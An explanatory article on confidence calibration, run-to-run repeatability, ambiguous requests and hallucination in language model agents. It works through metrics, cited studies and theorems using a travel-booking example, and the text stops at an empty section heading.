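# Calibration, run-to-run variance and ambiguous instructions in language model agents

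## Confidence, repeatability and ambiguity in an agent's work

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, calling tools such as search engines, databases and booking systems and reading the results. People use agents to change software, handle customer requests and buy things, so an agent's mistakes can cost money, and some cannot be reversed. How much supervision an agent needs depends a good deal on whether its reported confidence matches how often it succeeds, whether it does the same thing when it repeats a task, and how it handles a request that has more than one reasonable reading.

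Suppose that on Thursday 10 December a customer tells a language model agent that books travel to "book the usual flight on Friday". The agent buys a seat for the 11th and reports that it is 95% sure of having booked the right flight. An engineer then restores the booking system to its earlier state and sends the same words again. In this second run (a run is one complete attempt at a task), the agent buys a seat for the 18th and again reports 95%. The request didn't specify which Friday, and the agent chose one each time without asking. The reports of 95% cannot be accurate, because the customer meant only one date. If the agent picks each date in half its runs, it is right at most half the time. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) discusses nearly the same case, in which a flight-booking agent must either finalise a reservation or ask about dates,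 budget or layovers.

### How a model arrives at a date

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again. A tool call is also text, so the software draws the date in a booking the same way.

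A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the scores by the temperature T before converting them, which makes each probability proportional to its old value raised to the power 1/T. If the model gives the 11th a probability of 0.6 and the 18th 0.4 at temperature 1, two runs will pick different dates 48% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes 0.69 to 0.31, and at temperature 2 it becomes 0.55 to 0.45. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so every run should book the 11th, although small rounding differences in the computation can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. The model's uncertainty about the date is as large as before, but the bookings no longer reflect it.

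One early sampled choice can determine the rest of a run. Once the agent has searched for flights on the 11th, its trajectory (the record of its actions and their results) fills up with flights on the 11th, and each later step builds on that record. Oh and colleagues argue that this growing record, which often contains noisy results, also inflates the confidence that agents report.

The probabilities come from two stages of training. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example answers, human preferences between answers, or rewards for success. This shifts probability towards the kinds of answer that earned approval.

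A model's confidence can therefore mean two things. The first is the probability the model assigned to the tokens it produced. This measures how likely a particular wording was, and a model that is certain of a fact may still spread its probability over several ways of stating it. The second is stated confidence, the "95%" that the model writes out. The model generates that figure token by token like the rest of its text, and nothing in the mechanism forces it to match the 0.6 probability the model assigned to the date it chose.

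### Scoring confidence

An agent is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write this as Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, where c is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Miscalibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by similar confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

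Suppose the travel agent makes ten bookings for ten different customers. It reports 90% confidence on five of them and gets four right. It reports 70% on the other five and gets two right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 for the first group and 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 for the second. Each group contains half the bookings, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20. On average, the agent overstates its chances of being right by 20 percentage points.

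A forecaster that replaced the agent's reports with "60%" for every booking would have an ECE of exactly zero, because six of the ten bookings were right. But its forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which bookings to check. More generally, Lin and colleagues point out that a constant prediction equal to the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about individual cases.

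The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate successes from failures. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten bookings contain six successes and four failures, which makes 24 pairs. With one point for each correctly ordered pair and half a point for each tie, the agent gets 14 points from the successes it reported at 90% and 3 from those at 70%, so its AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. The constant forecaster ties on every pair and scores 0.5.

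The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If a booking has a 60% chance of being right, reporting a confidence of r gives an expected score of 0.6(1 − r)² + 0.4r², which is lowest at r = 0.6.

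| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, reporting 90% or 70% | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| A constant 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| The agent with its labels changed to 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The useless constant forecaster narrowly beats the agent on the Brier score. In a classical decomposition that Lin and colleagues describe, the score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. For the agent, this is 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.24. The constant forecaster has no penalty or credit, so its score is just the 0.24. Relabelling the agent's two confidence levels to match their actual accuracy removes the penalty and keeps the credit.

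Miscalibration can be fairly easy to correct if the model's scores already tend to rank right answers above wrong ones. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the calibration of neural networks had got worse as their classification errors fell, and that a simple rescaling of the scores was often the most effective correction. Adjusting the scores can't help a forecaster that gives every case the same probability to distinguish likely cases from unlikely ones.

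Ten answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the third row makes the agent look better calibrated than it is because the new labels come from the same ten bookings it scores. Even with plenty of data, ECE depends on the number of groups and where their edges lie, and Lin and colleagues cite work in which those choices changed the ranking of methods. For agents, multiplying the calibrated confidences from each step also may not give a calibrated confidence for the whole run.

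### Scoring repeatability

Two agents can have the same average accuracy even if one fails predictably on certain tasks and the other fails at random, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For example, suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time, but the first has a 60% chance on every task, while the second always succeeds on six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four. A company could safely give the second agent its six tasks and keep the rest for people. It couldn't divide the work this way with the first agent, which is equally likely to fail on any task.

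Two metrics with similar names illustrate the difference. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it for programming problems, where automatic tests can identify a correct program among many incorrect ones. The paper's model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Varied attempts help on this metric because only one has to succeed. For one small model, the best temperature was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred.

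A customer-service agent gets one attempt at each customer's request. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test built around simulated retail and airline customers, therefore proposed pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Of the two imaginary agents, the erratic one scores 0.999 on pass@8 but 0.017 on pass^8, while the other scores 0.6 on both. Real agents fall in between. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts.

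To estimate either metric, one runs a task n times and considers every possible choice of k runs from those n. The estimate of pass^k is the fraction of choices in which all k runs succeeded, and the estimate of pass@k is the fraction in which at least one did. If the travel agent books correctly in six runs out of ten, there are 120 ways to choose three runs. All three succeeded in 20 of them, so pass^3 is 20/120, or about 0.17. All three failed in 4 of them, so pass@3 is 116/120, or about 0.97. Plugging the observed rate of 0.6 into a formula for independent attempts gives 0.22 for pass^3 instead, and Chen and colleagues show that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k is biased.

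Rabanser and colleagues add a measure of consistency that does not reward success over failure. For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 0 when an agent succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails.

### Where the doubt comes from

Why was the travel agent's true chance of success so far below 95%? The request offers several candidates, and they call for different actions.

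Some of the doubt concerns what the customer means. "Friday" could be the 11th or the 18th, and a stricter reading is that the agent should wait until Friday and do the booking then. A better model with more knowledge of airlines would still have to choose between these readings. The agent can remove this doubt by asking the user a clarifying question before acting, though this causes a short delay.

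Other doubt comes from missing knowledge. For example, the agent may lack information about whether the 07:10 departure still exists. The timetable would show this, but the customer may well not know. The remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents or records for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Retrieval changes the text on which the model bases its next-token probabilities but not the model's parameters, so it can supply facts that postdate training or were never public. It helps only if the right record exists, the search finds it, and the model uses it.

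Tools are also a source of uncertainty. A booking system may time out, or show a seat that someone else bought a minute earlier. The agent can reduce this uncertainty by repeating the query or checking a second source, but not by asking the customer or reading more documents. Repeating the query won't reveal an error that the tool makes every time.

The word "usual" shows that these categories can overlap. It is ambiguous on its own, but for an agent with access to the customer's past bookings it is a gap in knowledge that one search can fill, unless the bookings show two flights that could equally be the usual one. Whether the agent should ask the customer or search therefore depends on what information it can access as well as on the wording of the request.

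Statisticians have long distinguished epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it cannot. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this division breaks down once a system can hold a conversation. The doubt about Friday is irreducible given only what the customer has typed so far, but the agent could reduce it by asking a question in its next message. They conclude that the label depends on the modeller's point of view, and they call for research on underspecified requests, follow-up questions that reduce the doubt, and ways for an agent to explain any remaining doubt in words. Lin and colleagues avoid having to choose the correct label by matching each doubt to a remedy.

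Oh and colleagues express the same mixture as a sum, in which the uncertainty of a whole run is the uncertainty in the initial request and task plus, for every step, the uncertainty in the agent's action and in what comes back from the user or the tools. Most existing methods estimate only the uncertainty in the agent's actions. Oh and colleagues also describe uncertainty that needs no remedy, because several next actions are often equally good. If four aisle seats would all suit the customer, it does not matter that the agent picks a different one each time. A high uncertainty score at a step is therefore not enough to tell whether the agent lacks knowledge or has several good options.

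### Why one confidence number cannot choose the remedy

An agent that reports 50% confidence may be unsure which of two dates is right or which of two versions of the timetable the request means. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to separate these two kinds of uncertainty. The model writes several clarified versions of the request and answers each one, and the method compares the answers. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. It is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. The total entropy is the sum of the part due to answers differing between clarifications and the average entropy that remains within each clarification.

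In the first case, the agent is evenly split between the 11th and the 18th, and once it has a date it always books the same flight. All of the 1 bit of uncertainty comes from differences between the clarifications, so the agent should ask. In the second case, the customer has named the date and the time, and the agent is evenly split between two airlines that might operate the flight. The uncertainty is again 1 bit, but no rewording of the request changes it, so all of it lies within each clarified version and the agent should consult the timetable. The calculation depends on the model generating the right clarifications. Hou and colleagues also make a stronger claim for the uncertainty between clarifications as a measure of ambiguity than for the uncertainty within them as a measure of ignorance.

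Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, apply a related idea to questions about medical databases, such as how many patients "over 18" have a certain skin disease, where "over 18" could refer to age at diagnosis or current age. They compute one score for disagreement across readings of the question and another for disagreement within a reading. The system answers if both scores are low. If the first is high, it sends the question back to the user, and if the second is high, it sends the answer to a human reviewer. If both are high, it does both.

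They also tested whether the second score adds anything, using five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and public questions whose alternative readings were already known. Among questions with above-median total disagreement, accuracy was 56.6% where answers were stable within each reading and 21.1% where they were not. A single score would group these cases together. The second score was still a modest predictor of individual failures, with a pooled AUROC of 0.63 against 0.55 for total disagreement, and it was close to chance on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

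An approach that takes less computation is to have the agent write down two numbers. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, prompts for action confidence (whether this step is the right one, given the task as understood) and request uncertainty (whether the user has left out something critical). When the second number passes a threshold, the program replaces the planned action with a request for clarification. Matsnev removed necessary details from half the tasks in a simulated household and compared the agents' questions with the tasks that needed them. Averaged over five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, the two-number prompt raised F1, a score lowered by both missed and needless questions, by 73% over a prompt for one confidence figure.

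When a request is ambiguous, a single uncertainty score can be low when it should be high. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) took 539 factual questions and wrote each in three forms: with one right answer, with several acceptable answers, and with so much context removed that nobody could answer without asking for clarification. It applied 16 measures of uncertainty to five models. Having several acceptable answers raised the scores. If N answers are equally good, each gets a probability of 1/N, and a score based on negative log probability rises to log N even though the model knows every answer. The ambiguity caused by missing context lowered the scores, because the models settled on one reading and answered it consistently. Their uncertainty came out lower than on questions they simply got wrong.

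GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on none of the 539 ambiguous questions, but the prompt demanded a one-sentence reply containing only the answer, which left almost no room for a question. The effect of ambiguity on its stated confidence is more informative. Stated confidence scored 0.855 on the clear questions and 0.305 when the ambiguous ones were added, on a scale where 0 is a random ranking of good and bad answers and 1 is a perfect one. The effect varied by model, and for Llama-3.3-70B stated confidence was the best of the 16 methods on the same mixture. A smaller check on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 also found that performance fell as more sources of uncertainty were added.

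### What disagreement between runs can mean

When the engineer's second run produces a different booking from the same request, any of the three failures could be involved. The agent may have lacked a fact, the request may have had two readings, both bookings may have been acceptable, or rounding differences may have decided between two nearly tied options. Counting disagreements between runs does not distinguish these causes.

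Changing one thing at a time helps to tell these causes apart. The engineer can add "I mean the 18th" and repeat the runs. If they now agree, the cause was ambiguity. If they still differ, the engineer can test for missing knowledge by adding the customer's past bookings or the current timetable. Setting the temperature to 0 removes deliberate randomness, so any remaining variation must come from the numerical computation or from tools and users that behaved differently. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses a second model for part of this diagnosis, which reads the conflicting answers and names the likely cause. It reports that clarifying the question has little effect when the real cause is missing knowledge. Letting a model diagnose itself looks riskier, because *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that models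 tend to call the question ambiguous and seldom report a lack of ability.

Agreement between runs needs the same caution. If the model gives the 11th a probability of 0.6, at temperature 0 it will book the 11th almost every time, even for a customer who meant the 18th. A method that infers confidence from agreement between runs would then rate the agent as nearly certain, whereas an agent whose confidence reflected the 0.6 would have reason to ask. A remedy for one of the failures can therefore hide another, so it matters what a repeated-run test holds fixed. Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions for their simulated customers, checking them against repeated trial runs, until each task had only one correct outcome. The customer's goal thus stays fixed from run to run while the conversation varies. The agent never sees those instructions and has to get the details from the customer, so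 a low pass^k on their test can mean that the agent failed to ask a question, broke a rule or misread a record.

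## What proofs say about confidence in language models

Suppose again that the travel agent's model gives the 11th a probability of 0.6. That number is useful only if customers who write such a request mean the 11th about six times in ten, and the sampling procedure doesn't guarantee that they do. Pretraining may bring a model's probabilities closer to such frequencies, though. A few mathematical results describe when that should happen, how many invented facts it leads to, and how later training and multi-step work can undo it. A theorem covers every model that meets its assumptions, including future models, but it is difficult to find out whether a particular model meets them.

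### Why text prediction tends to produce calibration

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its loss, which for each training text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) that if a model is miscalibrated, an easy change to it would lower this loss, so training should remove the miscalibration.

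To measure a model's confidence, they sample many answers to a question at temperature 1 and group the answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The largest group is the model's prediction, and the share of samples in that group is its confidence.

If a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them, a mechanical rule can improve it without information about which questions it got wrong. Whenever the largest group of answers holds 70% of the probability, the rule multiplies the probability of every answer in that group by 6/7 and of every other answer by 4/3, so that the shares become 60% and 40%. The loss rises by ln(7/6), or 0.154, on the questions where the largest group was right, and falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288, on the rest. The average change is 0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023, so the model predicts the text better.

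Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated on this measure exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its expected loss, even one that makes a different correction at each confidence level. The equivalence holds for any model, any way of grouping answers and any collection of questions. A second theorem extends it to models that are only close to calibrated.

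This doesn't yet show that any real model is calibrated. That conclusion also requires assuming that pretraining has already made every improvement the base model could easily have learned. The assumption is fairly weak, since the model doesn't have to be the best possible one. An earlier theorem shows that the best network in a given family can't be improved in any way that somewhat smaller networks could represent. This partly supports the assumption, though training doesn't necessarily find the best network.

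A language model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris answers less likely overall, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, before the wording of the answer is fixed. Suppose an answer starting with "Paris" always belongs to the Paris group, while an answer starting with "It's" ends up there half the time. The rule above shrinks the Paris group to 0.64 of its former weight relative to everything else. The model must then multiply the probability of starting with "Paris" by 0.64 and of starting with "It's" by 0.82, which is the average of 0.64 and 1, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. To do this, it needs to estimate at each token how likely its answer is to end up in the largest group. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with access to those estimates needs only a small additional circuit to make the adjustment. The adjustment depends only on which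 answer the model is likely to give, so the model doesn't need the right answer. The adjustment is therefore easy to represent, but whether training would find it remains a conjecture.

Together, the steps predict that a base model will be calibrated when it can estimate the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. It can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but much less plausibly for a maths problem that takes a page of working. The argument also assumes a loss like the one used in pretraining, so it neither supports nor rules out calibration after training that rewards preferred answers.

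Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments. The models came from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, and had 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

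Only base models that answered briefly or in a sentence were reliably calibrated. Nearly all of these were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated than the less accurate ones. Many models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training, were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained only to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour answers that people or other models preferred. This points to preference optimisation as a cause, since, unlike imitating examples, it uses a different kind of loss from pretraining.

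Chain of thought made the models poorly calibrated on the mathematics questions. Base models were unexpectedly underconfident, because their most common answer on GSM8K was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

Nakkiran and colleagues checked the supposed mechanism more directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the spread of final answers the model would give in each of the three styles. Across the fifteen combinations of model and style, the model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted well. This is a correlation, but one the theory predicts. Running the add-on doesn't require knowing the right answers.

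The same reasoning may explain why image classifiers often grew overconfident as they became more accurate. Their developers cared about classification errors and often kept training after the loss on new images had started to rise, whereas developers of language models watch the loss itself.

The theory is less encouraging for agents. An agent normally runs on a post-trained model and reasons at length before it acts, and the argument does not predict calibration under either condition. The argument also concerns agreement between sampled answers, so it does not cover a confidence figure, such as "95%", that an agent writes in its report. Finally, it requires questions that resemble the pretraining text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions.

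### Why a calibrated text predictor invents rare facts

Predicting text well can conflict with telling the truth. Many web pages mention that someone ate a particular dish at a particular café last Tuesday, so a good predictor gives such sentences a fair amount of probability. But one composed at random is almost certainly false. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use this observation to derive a lower bound on how often a calibrated model invents facts.

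The proof assumes conditions as favourable to the model as possible. Every statement in the training data is true, the world never changes, and each document contains at most one fact of the relevant type. The facts are arbitrary, so no rule connects them, and after training every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. There are far more possible falsehoods than truths. The model generates text without a prompt. It is calibrated if, among the statements it generates with a given probability, the average frequency in real text equals that probability.

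Suppose the training data consist of a million documents, each stating one fact about somebody's lunch, and 200,000 of those facts appear in only one document. The probability that the next document states a fact absent from the training data is then about 20%. If any one of the training documents had arrived last, its fact would have been new exactly when no other document stated it, which is true of 20% of the documents. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

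A calibrated model must therefore give at least about 20% of its probability to lunches it has never seen mentioned. It has no way to tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds for at least 99% of possible training sets of n documents:

Rate of invented facts ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

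With a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms in the lunch example are 0.0003 and 0.007. At least 19% of a perfectly calibrated model's statements about lunches would then be false. For a model with a miscalibration of 0.2, the bound would be negative, so it would not imply that any of the statements are false.

Nobody can raise the bound much without further assumptions. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple procedure that memorises the training facts, states a random one of them 80% of the time, and otherwise states a random unseen one. It is useless as a language model, but it is close to calibrated and invents facts at most 20% of the time.

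The bound applies only to facts that occur once and follow no pattern. It does not explain errors in arithmetic, because arithmetic follows rules. It also does not explain the invented book and article titles for which chatbots became notorious, because a real title usually appears in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that those errors may come from limits on how much a model can store.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that receive prompts and can decline to answer. Any model that generates text can also serve as a classifier, and the proof relies on this. The classifier counts a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong responses, and as an error otherwise. The proof tests this classifier on a mixture of half valid text and half random errors. The model's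 error rate when it generates text is at least twice the classifier's error rate, less one term for the ratio of valid to wrong responses and another for miscalibration. For a birthday that never appears in the training data, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, and the classifier can do little better than chance. It misclassifies about half the cases, so a calibrated model that offers a date will nearly always offer a wrong one.

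Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Someone who saw only one of those answers would have no warning that it was wrong, but the disagreement among the three would count as low confidence on the measure that Nakkiran and colleagues use. A model can thus invent facts at the rate the bound requires while disagreement among its repeated answers still indicates that it doesn't know them.

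#### Does this make invented facts inevitable?

The title of the 2024 paper can be read as a stronger claim than its theorem supports. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give a trivial counterexample of a program that never invents anything because it uses only a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program is also terrible at predicting text and badly miscalibrated in the theorem's sense. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 are partly consistent with this account. On a multiple-choice test, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that uses rewards.

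Developers do not have to choose between calibration and honesty. The theorem concerns whether the model produces statements as often as they occur in text. A post-trained model that answers "I don't know" to questions about obscure birthdays does not meet that standard, but the probabilities it states for its other answers could still be accurate. Lin and colleagues add that giving up calibration does not by itself prevent invented facts, because a miscalibrated model may invent them too, without any reliable signal that it is doing so.

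Another objection is that the setting is idealised. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real facts overlap and partly follow patterns, and that models might invent less than the bound suggests when documents contain several facts. Kalai and colleagues, however, expect higher error rates when the training text contains falsehoods.

Some researchers claim to have proved that every language model must hallucinate. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) present a proof that uses a diagonal argument. It lists all possible models and all possible inputs, then defines the true answer to the first input as something other than the first model's output, the true answer to the second input as something other than the second model's output, and so on, so that every model is wrong somewhere. An extension makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs, from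 which Mohsin and colleagues conclude that hallucination is pervasive. That doesn't follow, because an infinite set of inputs can still be a vanishing share of what people ask, just as there are infinitely many powers of two but they are very rare among large numbers. The proof also defines the true answers specifically so that the models get them wrong, and it counts an abstention as a wrong output. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, disputes that hallucination is inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and Vempala's bound is useful because it gives a rate and ties it to a property of the training data.

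### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but post-trained models still make things up. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how models are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing would still be better at a 1% chance. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer.

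They propose an old remedy, which is to take away points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and abstaining earns 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so abstaining is better. In general, if an answer has a chance p of being right and the penalty is L points, answering beats abstaining when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants answers only when confidence is above t therefore sets the penalty at t/(1 − t).

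| Points lost for an error | Confidence above which answering pays | Expected score of an answer with a 30% chance | Expected score of an answer with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers this way. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question itself. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains and one that often guesses will each score best under some scoring rules, and developers can dispute which rule is fair. If it is stated, a single model can be best under all of them by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the threshold the penalty implies. Testers can check for this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the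 error rates, without asking the model for a probability. A different approach scores the model on the accuracy of a probability it states, and has its own theorem about incentives.

The proof describes an ideal test-taker, and applying it to real models requires several further assumptions. One is that tests grade this way. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented details. Another assumption is that developers choose data, methods and models by these scores. This is plausible, but the theorem can't establish how companies behave. It also doesn't estimate how much of what a particular model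 invents comes from grading and how much from the statistical pressure of pretraining.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. Plain accuracy still ranks o4-mini slightly higher, but GPT-5-mini comes out ahead when the questions state a penalty for wrong answers.

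They also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The comparison at 0 doesn't test abstention, however, because abstaining can't help at that penalty and they changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers.

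All four models abstained more as the penalty rose. Without the safeguard, however, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so it would have done better by abstaining on every question. Grading by accuracy may have helped to create this overconfidence, but announcing a different grading rule at test time did not remove it.

#### Objections to penalties

No single penalty for errors suits every use, because a wrong capacity limit for a lift does more harm than an invented expansion of an acronym. "Net score", a metric in use by 2026, gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for an error, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% for every question. Kalai and colleagues prefer it to plain accuracy but think 50% is wrong for many purposes. They argue that even an arbitrary threshold is fair once the question states it.

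The theorem applies equally to models with retrieval, because a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing useful. Some questions have no findable answer, such as the birthday of someone who never published it, so better search will not raise accuracy to 100%.

A more serious gap for agents is that a score for "correct", "wrong" and "I don't know" gives no credit for other sensible replies, such as a clarifying question, which is often the best reply to an ambiguous request. A penalty for errors discourages a reckless booking but doesn't by itself make asking better than giving up. Kalai and colleagues also define errors using only the prompt and the response, which excludes errors that depend on unstated context. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones is wrong for that person, but the definition doesn't count this as an error.

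### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated run

Everything so far concerns a single answer, but an agent takes many steps. Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show that multiplying an agent's confidence at each step can give a wrong estimate of its chance of completing a task, even when every step is perfectly calibrated.

Even when an agent's confidence is calibrated at each step, multiplying those confidences can give the wrong probability of completing the task. Suppose a task has two steps that must both succeed, and a fair coin tossed before the run determines whether each one does. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, a confidence of 1/2 at each step is calibrated. The product is 1/4, but the agent completes the task 1/2 of the time. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, a confidence of 1/2 at each step is still calibrated and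 the product is still 1/4, but the agent never completes the task.

What matters is how the outcomes of the steps depend on each other. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With the coin this is 1/4 + ρ/4, which gives 1/2 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1. The range is narrower for two reliable steps. If each succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that both succeed must lie between 80% and 90%. For ten such steps, the chance that all succeed can be anywhere from 0 to 90%. It is 90% if all the steps fail in the same tenth of runs, and 0 if each step fails in a different tenth, because every run then contains exactly one failure. If the steps are independent, it is the product, 35%.

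The chance that a run succeeds always equals the chance that step one succeeds, times the chance that step two succeeds given that step one did, and so on. In the first coin example that is 1/2 × 1, and in the second it is 1/2 × 0. Calibration at each step does not supply these conditional chances. Lin and colleagues derive a limit on the error from using the unconditional chances instead. The limit depends on how strongly each step's success is correlated with the success of all earlier steps, and it is of little help for long tasks. In a typical run of 20 steps, the limit exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out once that correlation reaches about 0.13.

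These formulas treat a run as successful exactly when every step succeeds, so they don't allow a later step to repair an earlier failure. Many agents can make such repairs. If the travel agent searches for the wrong date, notices and searches again, one step has failed but the booking may still be right. The product of the step confidences would then underestimate the run's chance of success, for a reason unrelated to correlation.

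The result also depends on what counts as a successful step. Suppose a step counts as successful only if the task can still be completed afterwards. In the second coin example, the first step then always fails, because it either fails itself or leads to the next step failing, so a confidence of 1/2 is no longer calibrated. Lin and colleagues conclude that this choice of label removes the problem, though nobody can observe the label during the run. But it doesn't fix the first coin example, which only conditional chances fix. Each step there still succeeds on heads and fails on tails, so 1/2 is still calibrated for both, and the product is still 1/4 when the true chance is 1/2.

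Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed if the earlier ones had, and beyond a few steps the product of the average success rates was lower than the true rate. In a simpler experiment with chains of questions, only one of four conditions showed a positive correlation, and it was small. Positive correlation makes the product too low, so if the multiplied confidences of such an agent turn out far too high, the likely cause is overconfidence at the individual steps.

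### What the theorems leave open about a deployed agent

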